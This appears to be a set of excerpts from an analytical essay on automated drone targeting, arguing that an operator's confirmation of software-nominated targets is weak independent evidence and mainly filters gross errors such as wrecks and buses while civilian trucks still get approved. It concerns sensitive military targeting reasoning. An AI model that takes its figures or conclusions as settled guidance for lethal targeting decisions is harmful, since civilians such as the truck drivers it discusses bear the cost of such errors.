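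The account does not explain why three sources agreed on something false. A plausible reason is that men who have just heard that the enemy is near will take any movement for the enemy. In that case the snipers and gunners added little to the intercepts, and the combined ratio was much closer to 4 than to 64. The same can happen to a drone operator who hears that a convoy is hostile before looking at it. The firefight shows that agreement between sources is weak evidence when one of them prompted the others. One case can't show how often intelligence misleads, and plenty of strikes must have succeeded because of intelligence. If the decision rests on intelligence, the commander should record that, instead of citing the operator's confirmation as an independent reason.

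Ramos concludes instead that people should keep making the decision. In the essay's example, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A soldier weighs behaviour and context, while a computer compares patterns of pixels. Ramos would welcome software that combines sensor data and points out contradictions, as long as a person still makes the decision. This is a good argument for human judgement by someone who can see the child. An operator watching a poor feed also has only a pattern of pixels, and usually less context than a soldier on the spot. The argument therefore supports giving operators a better picture at least as much as it supports leaving the decision to them.

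The last argument for counting the operator's confirmation is that operators catch gross errors even when they can't make fine distinctions. The calculations support this. At 1.2 kilometres in the worked example, the TTP model gives about 63% success at identifying the twelve tracked vehicles, but 82% at telling tanks, trucks and armoured personnel carriers apart. An operator who can't tell an army truck from a civilian one may well notice that the software has marked a bus. The evaluator should therefore give a separate verdict for each row of the task statement, so that an approval can count as a check against mistakenly marking buses and wrecks at one distance, but civilian trucks only at a shorter one.

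How much the operator's confirmation protects people depends on which mistakes the software makes. Suppose the software nominates 500 targets, of which 450 are military trucks, 20 are civilian trucks and 30 are gross errors such as wrecks, generators and buses. The operator rejects 27 of the gross errors and approves every truck. The share of wrong targets falls from 10% to about 5%, but all 20 civilian trucks are still on the list. Many of the rejected errors would have wasted a drone, whereas a strike on any of the civilian trucks could kill its driver. If the next version of the software stops marking wrecks and buses, the operator will have few errors left to reject and will still approve the 20 civilian trucks.
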